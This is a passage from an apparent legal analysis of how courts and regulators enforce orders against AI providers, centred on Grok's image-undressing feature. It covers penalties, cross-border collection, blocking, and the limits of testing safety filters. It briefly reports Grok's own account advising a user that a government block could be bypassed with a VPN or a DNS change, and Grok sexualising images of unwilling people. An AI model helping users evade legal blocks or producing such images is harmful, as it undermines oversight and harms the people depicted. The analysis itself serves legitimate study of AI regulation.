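The Amsterdam judge required each company to explain in writing how it had complied. A false or vague explanation can be held against the company later, but a written explanation does not prove that the safeguards work.

Outsiders cannot realistically confirm a very low failure rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure. A charity running one test a minute nonstop would need almost six years, and the provider would probably suspend its account before then. The provider can run the same tests in days. It can also examine real requests, which are better evidence because users try things that testers don't think of.

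A judge could therefore appoint an independent expert with access to the provider's systems. The expert would use test prompts that the provider had not seen, since it could otherwise adjust the filter to pass them. Each product would need its own tests, because Grok on X may block a request that the phone app accepts. The expert would repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model. To check real traffic, the expert could review a random sample of outputs and those that users had reported. This would expose some users' private conversations, so the judge would need to restrict who sees them and how long the expert keeps them.

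None of this works properly for child abuse material. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess such images, even to test whether a model can produce them. An expert whose test produced one could be committing the offence the order was meant to prevent. The companies behind Grok gave this as their reason for never having tested prompts that mention a child's age.

As a partial substitute, engineers can send prohibited requests to the input filter with the image generator disconnected, so that no picture results. This measures how often the input filter fails, but not whether the model would have made the image or the output filter would have caught it. The provider can also check whether the model represents both children and adult nudity, since a model that does may be able to combine them. Finally, it can scan real outputs and report what it finds to the authorities, but this detects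 images only after they have been made.

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child protection groups test models for this material under strict conditions. A judge in a country without such an exception cannot simply order the tests, but can make the provider bear the consequences of the uncertainty, as the Amsterdam judge did, or require it to disable all sexual content until the provider has convincing indirect evidence.

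### Models that people have already downloaded

Everything so far assumes that the provider runs the model. If it has published the weights, its filters and system instructions don't come with them, and anyone who runs a copy decides whether to add any. Users can also retrain the model, which makes the fragility of unlearning a serious problem.

A court can order the developer to stop distributing the model's weights and to publish a safer version, but it cannot order the developer to retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. When Runway deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the website Hugging Face in August 2024, users who had copies put them back online. Researchers at Stanford had found links to child abuse images in the model's training data and urged developers to stop distributing models based on it that lacked safeguards. Even if the developer cooperates fully,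 a court can expect only to make the model somewhat harder to find.

The reasoning in the German cases would also lead to different defendants. In Hamburg, xAI was liable because it ran the account that published the statement. If someone else ran a downloaded Grok model and published the same falsehood, Campact would have to sue that person. Under the Munich judges' reasoning, every copy of a model that has memorised a song's lyrics contains a copy of those lyrics. A website that offers the weights in Germany might then be distributing the lyrics, which would give GEMA someone to sue in Germany even if the developer is out of reach.

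An order before release is far more effective, because the developer still holds the only copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests what a judge could ask for. The researchers removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, much longer than models protected by the usual methods, and were not noticeably worse at other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, and the developer must filter the data before training for the method to work.

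The claimant would have to go to court before the weights are public, often with only predictions about what the model will do. The Cologne judges in the Meta case put such predictions aside because the outcomes were not yet foreseeable enough. If other courts do the same with open-weight models, claimants will have the evidence they need only when an order can no longer reach most of the copies.

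## Daily penalties and their collection abroad

A provider that can change its model to comply with a court order may still find it cheaper not to. Courts try to prevent this by imposing financial penalties for disobedience or punishing the people responsible. Legal systems differ in how the judge sets the penalty, who receives the money and whether a manager can go to prison.

### Who sets the sum and who receives it

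| Sanction | How the judge sets the sum | Who receives it | Maximum | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French astreinte | A rate in advance, then a total after the breach | The claimant | None in the statute | No |
| Dutch dwangsom | A lump sum or a rate, in advance | The claimant | The judge may set one | Only by a separate order, as a last resort |
| German fine for breaking a ban | After each violation | The state | €250,000 per violation | Up to six months, or two years in total |
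| German penalty for failing to act | After the failure | The state | €25,000 each time | Up to six months, or two years in total |
| English contempt of court | After a finding of contempt | The state | None in the High Court | Up to two years |
| American civil contempt | Usually a rate that runs until the defendant obeys | The court or the claimant | No general limit | Until the defendant obeys |

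The Dutch system is the most convenient for a claimant. Under the statute in the Staatsblad (1977), the Dutch official gazette, the penalty starts to run only after the judgment is served, and the judge may allow the defendant extra time. The party that won the order keeps all the money and can send a bailiff to collect it without another judgment, so a defendant that denies the violation has to go to court itself. But each day's penalty lapses after six months unless the claimant demands it. If Grok broke the Amsterdam order in April 2026, Offlimits had lost that month's penalties by the end of October unless it had sent a demand.

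A Dutch judge has little power to reduce a penalty afterwards. Ploum explains in *Artikel 611d Rv* that the judge may suspend, reduce or cancel it if obeying the order has become impossible, but not because the sum seems unfair. The companies behind Grok told the Amsterdam District Court that nobody could guarantee 100 percent compliance, and they might use that argument again to avoid a penalty. It would probably fail because xAI can always switch the function off, even if a perfect filter may be impossible.

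A French claimant has to go back to a judge, who fixes the total in a step called liquidation. The judge considers how the defendant behaved and any difficulty it had in obeying. Since 2022, France's highest civil court has also required the total to be proportionate to what is at stake in the dispute. A provider that made a real effort to comply may therefore pay much less than the original rate would produce.

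German courts fine a defendant only if the claimant asks, and negligence is enough, according to *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The guide gives a limit of €250,000 per violation, but €25,000 for orders to do something that only the defendant can do, such as handing over information. An order to explain how a filter works would probably fall under the lower limit. Forty violations at the full €250,000 would cost €10 million, the same as the Amsterdam maximum for one company. A model could produce forty prohibited outputs in a minute, though a German court may treat a run of similar outputs as one violation, and first fines are usually far below the limit.

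Managers fear prison more than company fines, which fall on the shareholders. In England, a director who knowingly lets the company break an order can go to prison even if the company was the only defendant. But the police can arrest only someone who is in the country, and governments do not normally extradite people for civil contempt. The main effect of an English or German sentence on a manager in Palo Alto would be to discourage travel to that country.

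### When disobedience is cheaper

Suppose obeying an order costs a company *c* a day in lost sales and engineering work. Disobeying costs it a penalty of *F* a day, which it has a probability *p* of having to pay. A company that cares only about money obeys when

*c* < *p* × *F*.

The probability *p* depends on whether the claimant can prove the violation and then collect the money. If Offlimits had a 60 percent chance of proving a violation and then a 50 percent chance of collecting, *p* would be 0.3. A penalty of €100,000 a day would then influence the company no more than a guaranteed loss of €30,000 a day.

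The maximum penalty matters just as much. Each of the three companies in the Amsterdam case can owe at most €10 million, or €30 million in total. A company that breaks the order every day reaches its maximum after 100 days and owes nothing for any later day, so its average daily penalty falls the longer it continues. If Offlimits had served the judgment on the day the judge gave it, a company that broke the order every day from then on would have reached the maximum on 3 July 2026.

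| Days of disobedience | Penalty for one company | Average per day | Obeys if its daily cost is below (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €5 million | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| 100 | €10 million | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| 200 | €10 million | €50,000 | €25,000 |
| 365 | €10 million | €27,400 | €13,700 |
| 730 | €10 million | €13,700 | €6,850 |

If switching off the function cost xAI 20,000 subscribers who each pay €30 a month, it would lose about €20,000 a day. At *p* = 0.5, obeying the order would cost xAI less than breaking it for 100 days. But if xAI expected to keep the function on for more than 250 days, it would save money by disobeying from the start. Offlimits could respond by asking for a new order with a higher penalty, but that would take another lawsuit and probably another month or more.

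The Amsterdam appeal court had considered this problem 16 days before the Grok judgment, in Bits of Freedom's case against Meta. The group wanted Facebook and Instagram to remember when a user chose a feed that was not based on profiling. A judge had ordered this in October 2025, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. The appeal court held that a penalty must suit the circumstances, above all the debtor's finances and conduct, and that Meta would reach the €5 million maximum too soon for it to be enough of an incentive. It raised the maximum to €10 million but refused the €100 million that Bits of Freedom wanted. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the old maximum in 50 days, the new one in 100 days and the one Bits of Freedom wanted in 1,000 days.

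Meta had mostly obeyed by then. The appeal court had suspended the order until 31 December 2025, and Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026. Five million euros is less than half an hour of the Meta group's worldwide revenue, so Meta could easily have afforded to refuse. It must have considered other consequences, such as trouble with regulators and the embarrassment of defying a court in a country where it does business. The model leaves these out, so it probably underestimates how often large companies obey. The order bound only Meta's Irish company, which needed its American parent's help to make the changes and evidently got it.

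But Meta complied late, and about 4 percent of users would not see the changes until mid-March because Meta was still looking for bugs. The penalty applied to every day on which Meta did not fully comply. If the delay for those users counts as non-compliance, Meta was in violation for 74 days, from 1 January to 15 March. The penalties would then total €7.4 million and would have passed the old maximum on 19 February. The judges did not decide whether Meta owed anything.

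### Penalties that grow with the company

A fixed penalty matters less to a company as it grows. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can instead make a very large platform pay up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply. The Act sets no maximum number of days. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year.

| Annual turnover | Highest daily penalty at 5 percent |
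|---|---|
| $430 million (xAI without X, at its reported rate in late 2025) | $59,000 |
| $1 billion | $137,000 |
| $15 billion to $16 billion (SpaceX, reported for 2025) | $2.1 million to $2.2 million |
| $50 billion | $6.8 million |

According to press reports, xAI's AI business took in about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. The table's annual rate is based on that figure. The Amsterdam penalty was worth $115,350 a day at the time, by the exchange rate Cyprus Mail used, or about twice what a 5 percent penalty on that business alone would have been. The percentage penalty would be the larger of the two only if annual turnover exceeded about $840 million.

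The size of the penalty depends on whose turnover counts. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and a penalty based on the whole group's turnover would be about 36 times as large as one based on xAI's alone. The Act applies to X as a platform, so the Commission would also have to establish that Grok falls under X's duties. Vergnolle argues that it does, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or closely connected to it. X seems to have taken a different view, since none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

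Private claimants cannot ask for this penalty, and the Commission has been slow. It opened its investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026 and had reached no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, 311 days later. The Act allows interim measures in urgent cases, and the Commission can also enforce those with daily penalties. By contrast, the €120 million that X is contesting is a fine for past breaches. It is four times the total exposure in Amsterdam, but it followed a two-year investigation, as Cook and Chan report.

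### Collection in another EU country

Offlimits can collect most easily from X's Dublin company. Under the Brussels I bis Regulation, a judgment that is enforceable in one EU country is enforceable in the others without further court approval. The same rule covers interim orders if the court had jurisdiction over the substance of the case and the defendant had notice of it, as in Amsterdam. An Irish court could refuse enforcement only on narrow grounds, such as a clear conflict with Irish public policy.

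Under Article 55, another member state enforces a daily penalty only if the court that ordered it has "finally determined" the amount. The Amsterdam order sets a rate and a maximum but no amount owed. A bailiff can collect on that basis within the Netherlands. To collect in Dublin, Offlimits would first have to return to a Dutch court, prove how many days the company broke the order, and get a judgment for the total.

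The EU's Court of Justice explained this rule in 2015. A Belgian court had set a penalty for each day a mother kept two children from visiting their father, and the father tried to collect it in Finland, where she had moved. The Court held that the Belgian courts had to work out the total first, because counting violations means judging whether and why someone disobeyed. For an AI model, that judgment could be heavily disputed. Offlimits might have proof of a prohibited video on five days, while the company disputes whether the person in it lived in the Netherlands.

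Courts in one EU country can also enforce a fine payable to another EU state. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Fining abroad is fine* (2011) describes a case in which a Düsseldorf court had fined a company for breaking an injunction, and in 2007 the winning party asked a Dutch court to enforce the decisions. The company appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether such a fine was a civil matter. The Court held in 2011 that it was, because the dispute concerned a private patent right, even though the German treasury would receive the money. By the same reasoning, a fine for breaking the Munich injunction over Google's AI Overviews could be enforceable in Ireland.

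### Yahoo and the Paris penalty

American courts are much less willing to collect foreign penalties. Under an old rule, one country's courts do not enforce another's penal laws, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes any "fine or other penalty". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that the test is whether the foreign court was punishing an offence against the public or giving a private person a remedy, whatever the payment is called.

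The best-known internet case began in April 2000, when two French groups, LICRA and the student union UEJF, sued Yahoo in Paris over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. On 22 May a judge ordered Yahoo to keep people in France away from the auctions and from some other material. Yahoo said it had no technical means to comply fully, so the judge consulted three experts. They found that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of its users in France from their internet addresses, and noted that it already showed those users advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking auction visitors for their nationality would raise the share to almost 90 percent.

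On 20 November the judge gave Yahoo three months to obey and set a penalty of 100,000 francs, about €15,000, for each day after that. The May order had threatened €100,000 a day. Yahoo did not pursue an appeal in France. A month after the November order, it asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed in 2001, ruling that enforcement would violate the First Amendment.

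The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), without giving a final answer. Some judges thought the case was premature, partly because nobody knew whether the French judge would still find Yahoo in breach.

Yahoo had complained that the penalty hung over it like the sword of Damocles. If it had broken the order every day, it would have owed roughly €27 million by the time of the ruling. Judge Fletcher, who wrote the main opinion, replied that an American court was "exceedingly unlikely" to enforce such a penalty, whatever the First Amendment might require. He relied on four features of the French orders:

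- The translations in the court file called the astreinte a "penalty".
- The French judge had found a violation of the French Penal Code.
- The orders were meant to prevent a threat to public order.
- The money would go to the government.

The last of these is doubtful, because an astreinte in a French civil case normally goes to the claimant.

LICRA and UEJF never asked for the penalties. In early 2001 Yahoo banned auctions of items that promote hateful groups, which satisfied the two organisations, though they kept the right to return to the French court. Yahoo insisted that it had changed its policy for its own reasons. The French groups got most of what they wanted, even though Yahoo had probably never faced much risk of having to pay in America.

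### The Picasso photographs

Ten years later, the same court took a more favourable view of an astreinte. Yves Sicre de Fontbrune owned the rights to a catalogue of almost 16,000 photographs of Picasso's works. Alan Wofsy, an American art editor, copied some of them into two books, which he offered at a fair in Paris. In 2001 a French appeal court banned him from using the photographs, with an astreinte of 10,000 francs for each violation, and separately awarded 800,000 francs in damages. In 2012 another French judge found that Wofsy had broken the ban and set the total penalty at €2 million.

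De Fontbrune sued in California to collect the astreinte. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the astreinte was meant to make Wofsy obey, not to compensate de Fontbrune. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016) after considering four questions from California case law: whether the award was meant to compensate someone or to punish an offence against the public, whether the case was civil or penal, who would receive the money, and whether the sum was mandatory. The French courts had protected a private copyright in a civil case, the money would go to de Fontbrune, and the French judge had been free to choose the amount.

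The judges compared the astreinte to American civil contempt, which also aims to compel obedience, but they did not hold that every astreinte is enforceable. They treated the passage on penalties in *Yahoo* as a remark unnecessary to the decision, and distinguished it because the Paris orders rested on criminal law.

French courts had already been as willing to enforce an American penalty. A US court had ordered Richard Blech, an American living in France, to help trace assets from a fraud, and threatened him with a penalty that started at $100 a day and doubled daily. He ended up owing about $13 million, a total that such doubling reaches in 17 days. In 2009 France's highest civil court classified the penalty as an astreinte and held that it was civil and enforceable.

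De Fontbrune won in 2016 but was not paid. He died while the appeal was pending, and his family continued the case. The dispute then turned to whether French copyright law was contrary to American public policy because it has no "fair use" exception, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fair Use, the First Amendment, and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*. IP Update's *A Work of Art* (2022) reports that in July 2022 the Ninth Circuit again reversed a ruling for Wofsy and sent the case back. That was 21 years after the original ban and ten years after the French judge fixed the sum.

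### How an American court might treat the Grok penalty

Offlimits could try to collect from xAI in California and X Corp in Texas, which together account for €20 million of the €30 million. It has good answers to some of the four questions in *De Fontbrune*. The case was civil, the judge chose the amount, and the money goes to Offlimits. The ban on undressing images protects individual rights under the GDPR, much as the French ban in that case protected a copyright.

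xAI would reply that Offlimits has suffered no loss of its own and sued in the public interest. Judge Fletcher wrote in *Yahoo* that a payment can be penal if it goes to someone "suing in the interest of the whole community to redress a public wrong". The ban on sexual images of children is an even better argument for xAI, because it refers to what counts as child pornography under Dutch law, and that is criminal law. The Dutch judge attached one daily sum to both bans. If Offlimits wants a penalty that it can collect in California, it would be wise to prove violations of the undressing ban and have a Dutch court fix a total for those alone.

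Offlimits would also need a judgment that is "final, conclusive, and enforceable" in the country where it was issued. An urgent Dutch order is enforceable immediately but does not bind the judge in a later main case, so xAI could argue that it is not conclusive. De Fontbrune had a separate judgment for his €2 million, and Offlimits would probably need one too, and perhaps a ruling in a full lawsuit. X Corp could also argue that a decision about California's statute does not bind a court in Texas, although Texas has adopted a similar statute.

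A German fine would be harder to collect abroad because the money goes to the German state. If xAI broke the Hamburg injunction over Grok's false statement about Campact and a judge fined it €250,000, an American court would very likely refuse to enforce the fine. A fine under the Digital Services Act has the same problem because the Commission imposes it as a regulator and the money goes to the EU budget.

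### Libel and the Hague Convention

Campact would have had a second problem in the United States even if German law had given it the money. In the 1990s, American courts began refusing to enforce foreign libel judgments that conflicted with the First Amendment, as the Transnational Litigation Blog recounts. Congress made this law in the 2010 SPEECH Act, mainly in response to an English judgment against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American writer whose book on terrorist financing had sold 23 copies in England.

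Under the SPEECH Act, an American court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction by American constitutional standards. If the defendant is an online service, the judgment must also be consistent with Section 230. The person who lost abroad can ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for an attempt to collect it.

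The Act covers only defamation and similar claims, so it would not protect xAI from a penalty over undressing images. It could matter a great deal when a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime. To enforce a Dutch or German order against such a statement in an American court, a politician would usually have to show that the provider knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, as American law requires for public figures. This is hard to show when no employee had read the statement.

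A Dutch claimant cannot use the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 to enforce a judgment in California, because the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Countries that join the convention agree to enforce one another's civil judgments. It has applied between most of the EU and Ukraine since 2023, and the United Kingdom joined in 2025.

Even between countries that have joined, the Convention leaves out much of what an AI claimant needs. It excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and regulators' fines, and it does not treat interim measures as judgments. The Grok order therefore falls outside the Convention because it is interim, and the ban on undressing images would probably also fall outside it as a privacy case.

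The hospitals would do little better after a full trial. The Convention has a rule for claims of physical injury and damage to tangible property, but it requires the act that directly caused the harm to have happened in the court's country. If the attackers and the provider's servers were both abroad, a judgment for an injured patient might not qualify. The hospitals would have a better chance if the provider had defended the case without objecting to the court's jurisdiction, because the Convention accepts that as a separate basis for enforcement.

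### Google's debt in Russia

A judge who worries that a company will hold out until a penalty reaches its maximum might set no maximum and let the penalty grow. Russian courts have tried this against Google. In 2020 YouTube blocked the channel of Tsargrad, a nationalist broadcaster whose owner was under American sanctions. In April 2021 a Moscow court ordered Google to restore the account or pay a penalty of 100,000 roubles a day, doubling every week. The courts limited the total to one billion roubles for the first nine months, after which it could grow without limit. Other broadcasters won similar orders after YouTube blocked Russian state media in 2022.

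A penalty that doubles weekly soon becomes too large to pay. After *n* full weeks, the total is 700,000 × (2^*n* − 1) roubles. Without a maximum, it exceeds the world's annual economic output after about 34 weeks. By October 2024, Russian media put the combined claims of 17 broadcasters at two undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros. The formula reaches that total in just under two years. A Kremlin spokesman said he could not pronounce the number and called the demand symbolic.

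The broadcasters tried to collect in several other countries, including Turkey and South Africa. Google responded by suing them in California and London. Its contracts with the broadcasters barred them from suing in Russia, though a 2020 Russian law lets people under sanctions ignore such clauses. In January 2025 the High Court in London ordered three of the broadcasters not to enforce their judgments outside Russia. No broadcaster is known to have collected a significant part of the debt abroad, and Google has not restored the channels.

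In the model's terms, the Russian courts raised *F* without limit while *p* fell almost to zero for everything outside the country. Once the penalty exceeded what bailiffs could find in Russia, increasing it further gave Google no extra reason to obey. The increases may even have helped Google abroad, because a foreign judge can more easily treat so large a sum as a punishment or as contrary to public policy. Tsargrad says it did collect about one billion roubles, and Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022 after the authorities seized its bank account.

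A doubling penalty quickly got Twitter, now X, to obey a court in its own country. In February 2023 a federal judge in Washington ordered the company to give prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account, and threatened it with a penalty of $50,000 a day, doubling every day. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. It could not leave the United States to avoid paying, whereas Google could let its Russian subsidiary go bankrupt.

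## Blocking, assets and local partners

When a foreign AI provider disobeys a court and keeps its money abroad, the state can still act against the internet providers, app stores, banks and business customers that connect it with local users. Most of these companies cannot easily leave the country, and they have little reason to defy its courts for another company's product.

| Who receives the order | What they have to do | Main weakness |
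|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | Refuse to connect customers to the service | Users can get around the block |
| App stores | Remove the app | The website and installed copies may go on working |
| Banks and customers | Hold or hand over money they owe the provider | Much of the money may never enter the country |
| Local staff | Answer for the company's disobedience | They may have no power over the model |
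| Hosting companies | Stop running the service | The provider can use servers elsewhere |
| Business customers | Take the model out of their products | Harmless users lose it too |

An internet provider can block a service by its domain name or its numerical address. To block the name, the provider changes its DNS server, which looks up the numerical address for each name. This is quick, but users can switch to another DNS server in their phone's settings. A block on the numerical address is harder to evade, but it may also block many unrelated sites that share the address. Users can get around both kinds of block with a VPN.

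European judges have to keep such blocks proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice allowed an Austrian court to order an internet provider to block a pirate film site, as long as users did not needlessly lose access to lawful material. Two years earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had held that Turkey violated free expression when a court blocked all of Google Sites, a service for building web pages, because of one site. A general-purpose chatbot is more like Google Sites than a pirate film site, so if it digitally undresses people in photos but also helps students with algebra, a judge would probably have to try a narrower order first.

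App stores tend to be cautious because they risk a lot for someone else's product. A 2024 American law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, exposed app stores and hosting companies to penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok went offline in January 2025 and returned within a day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for almost four weeks, though people who had already installed it could still use it.

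A claimant can also try to seize the provider's local income. If X's Dublin company owed Offlimits penalties under the Amsterdam order, a Dutch bailiff could seize what Dutch advertisers owed X. Subscription payments would be harder to seize, because a Dutch customer who subscribes on an iPhone pays Apple's Irish company.

Pressure on staff is the harshest of these measures and often punishes the wrong person. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice-president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drug case. He did not run WhatsApp, and an appeal judge released him the next day. Governments can also use this pressure against political opponents. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app after the authorities reportedly threatened their employees in Russia.

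### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil used nearly all of these measures against X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered X to suspend accounts in an investigation that followed the January 2023 attack on government buildings in Brasília. In April 2024 Elon Musk said X would restore the accounts.

On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office after Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative. The closure protected the representative but put X in breach of a second rule, because Brazilian law required the company to have a legal representative. This breach was much easier to prove than one involving accounts. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a replacement, and the court served the summons through a post on X.

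X let the deadline pass. On 30 August Moraes ordered Brazil's internet providers to block X until it obeyed his earlier orders, paid R$18.3 million in fines (about $3.3 million) and appointed a representative. He set a daily fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. He also told app stores to remove VPN apps but suspended that instruction the same day because it could cause unnecessary disruption.

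Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian funds of Starlink, which provides satellite internet in Brazil and belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. On 1 September, Starlink told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X until its funds were unfrozen. Two days later it agreed to block X. On 13 September the government took R$18.35 million from X and Starlink to cover the fines, and Moraes released the rest of Starlink's funds.

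X remained blocked because it had not met the other conditions. On 18 September many Brazilians could reach it again after X moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. Internet providers could not block X's new addresses without also blocking other Cloudflare customers. X said the restored access was accidental. Cloudflare separated X's traffic by the next day, and Moraes imposed a further fine of R$5 million for each day of access. X then suspended the accounts, named a representative and paid what it still owed. The fines totalled about $5.2 million. Brazil lifted the block on 8 October, 38 days after it began.

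Brazil got what it had asked for, but the case does not show which measure persuaded X. The fines were small for a company of X's size. The loss of users was probably more serious, since the rival network Bluesky gained over a million Brazilian users in the first two days. The freeze on Starlink's funds solved the problem of collecting the fines, but it is hard to defend because Starlink was a different company with different shareholders. The president of Brazil's lower house criticised the freeze, and even Moraes' colleagues reportedly thought it excessive.

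SpaceX now owns xAI, which puts Grok and Starlink in the same corporate group. A company does not normally have to pay its sister company's debts, so a Dutch court would need a specific reason to let a debt over Grok be collected from Starlink's money.

A civil claimant could not easily repeat Brazil's approach. Moraes was leading a criminal investigation and could add measures on his own initiative. The Amsterdam judge could rule only on what Offlimits requested, and only against the companies it had sued. Offlimits would have to bring another case to make Dutch internet providers block Grok.

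### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

*Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that the two countries were the first to block Grok. Indonesia acted on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia a day later, less than two weeks after X launched the editing feature. In both countries, a government body made the decision without first going to court.

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reports that the communications regulator relied on X's explanations and "initial assurances", and that it would continue to monitor Grok. The regulator had received 17 complaints, a poor measure of the number of victims, since most people never learn that someone has made such an image of them. According to The Sun's *Malaysia lifts suspension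 on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), the regulator had also hired lawyers to start legal proceedings but did not explain what kind.

Indonesia asked for more and waited longer, restoring access after three weeks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X Corp had first sent the communications minister a list of promises, which ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes as stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to some features, tighter internal rules and an incident response procedure. The ministry said it would keep checking these measures and block Grok again if it found violations.

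Under the terms described by The Star and ANTARA, neither government made access depend on passing a test. The Amsterdam judge later refused to accept similar assurances from the companies. Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising pictures of unwilling people in early February, around the time Indonesia restored access. X had also announced its main restrictions in mid-January, while regulators in several other countries were investigating, so the two blocks can explain only part of X's decision.

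The blocks were easy to evade. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users got around them with free or cheap VPNs. Grok's account on X replied to one user that the Malaysian block was "pretty lightweight" and that a VPN or a changed DNS setting would bypass it. A chatbot is an unreliable source on its own availability, but the technical advice was correct.

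Even a perfect block would have had the same limit as geoblocking, since users everywhere else could still have undressed Malaysians.

### Measuring the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT gives a better estimate of how a block affects ordinary users. On 31 March the data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users itself, and restored access on 28 April after answering the authority's privacy concerns.

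Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT with four after it, then compared the change in Italy with that in Austria, France and Spain, where people still had ChatGPT. This design removes influences common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

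Overall, they found no significant effect on output, but Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4 percent. This result weakens when they correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

The chance that less experienced users, those with accounts from 2017 or later, produced any code on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to fix, or had distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell which, because they had no data on how people used it.

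An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban. That figure came from a sample of about 8,000 users, but it applied only to those who listed an employer or other organisation, and it measured only software releases, which are rare. The chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent, while broader measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of a ban's effect.

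To measure evasion, they used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than this estimate, and it averaged about 21 points higher over the week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

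These figures show that many people looked for a way around the ban, but not how many found one, because searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one, and daily data on VPN use was not available. Some of those who stayed on GitHub may also have regained access to ChatGPT within hours, which would hide part of the ban's effect.

A judge should be careful about concluding from this study that a block does little harm. ChatGPT was only four months old, programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, and the study covered four days of public coding work. A block on a model that hospitals and banks had built into their systems would be far more disruptive.

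Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks. A block may therefore keep out a company with 500 paid accounts but not a teenager with a free VPN, which would make it better at reducing the provider's income than at protecting victims.

### When the AI provider is the local partner

In June 2026 a federal judge in New York acted through an AI provider to restrain people the court could not reach directly. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that, in a case brought by Google, the judge barred an alleged Chinese cybercrime group from using Google's AI model Gemini and other AI tools to run text message scams.

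American officials cannot arrest people in China, but Google, an American company, runs Gemini and can close their accounts without a judge's permission. An injunction is more useful against other companies, because under federal rules it also binds anyone who has notice of it and actively helps a defendant violate it. A hosting firm or another AI provider that receives a copy so has good reason to cut the group off too. The group can still open accounts under false names or switch to an open-weight model.

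The hospitals in the earlier example could seek a similar order if the provider was willing to help. If it was not, their court would need to act against another company within its jurisdiction. If a cloud company ran the model for local customers from a data centre in that country, a judge could order the company to stop. Local businesses that use the model would be affected immediately, but the attackers could keep using servers elsewhere. The order would therefore put pressure on the provider without directly protecting the hospitals.

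### Courts and regulators on the clock

The responses to Grok's editing feature show how much the pace depends on the procedure.

| Step | Days after launch | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 12 | Users lost easy access |
| Malaysia blocks Grok | 13 | Users lost easy access |
| The European Commission opens its investigation | 28 | Nothing yet for users |
| The Amsterdam judge gives judgment | 87 | A ban with a daily penalty |
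| The EU ban on nudification tools takes effect | 338 | A ban throughout the EU |
| The Commission's investigation is still open | 339 | No decision |

Regulators were both the fastest and the slowest authorities to act. Indonesia and Malaysia could act within days because they gave orders only to local companies and did not first have to prove a case against X. The Commission was the slowest because it must let a company read the file and reply before it can find a breach, and it was preparing a decision that would have to survive a challenge in the EU's courts.

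The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram shows how long enforcement can take. The case began in April 2024. More than two and a half years later, the findings in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) are still provisional, and Meta can contest them.

Another reason to worry about the Grok investigation, according to Vergnolle, is that the US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. She also found that one of X's own reports classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A regulator that relies on such reports may not see a danger until it has caused harm.

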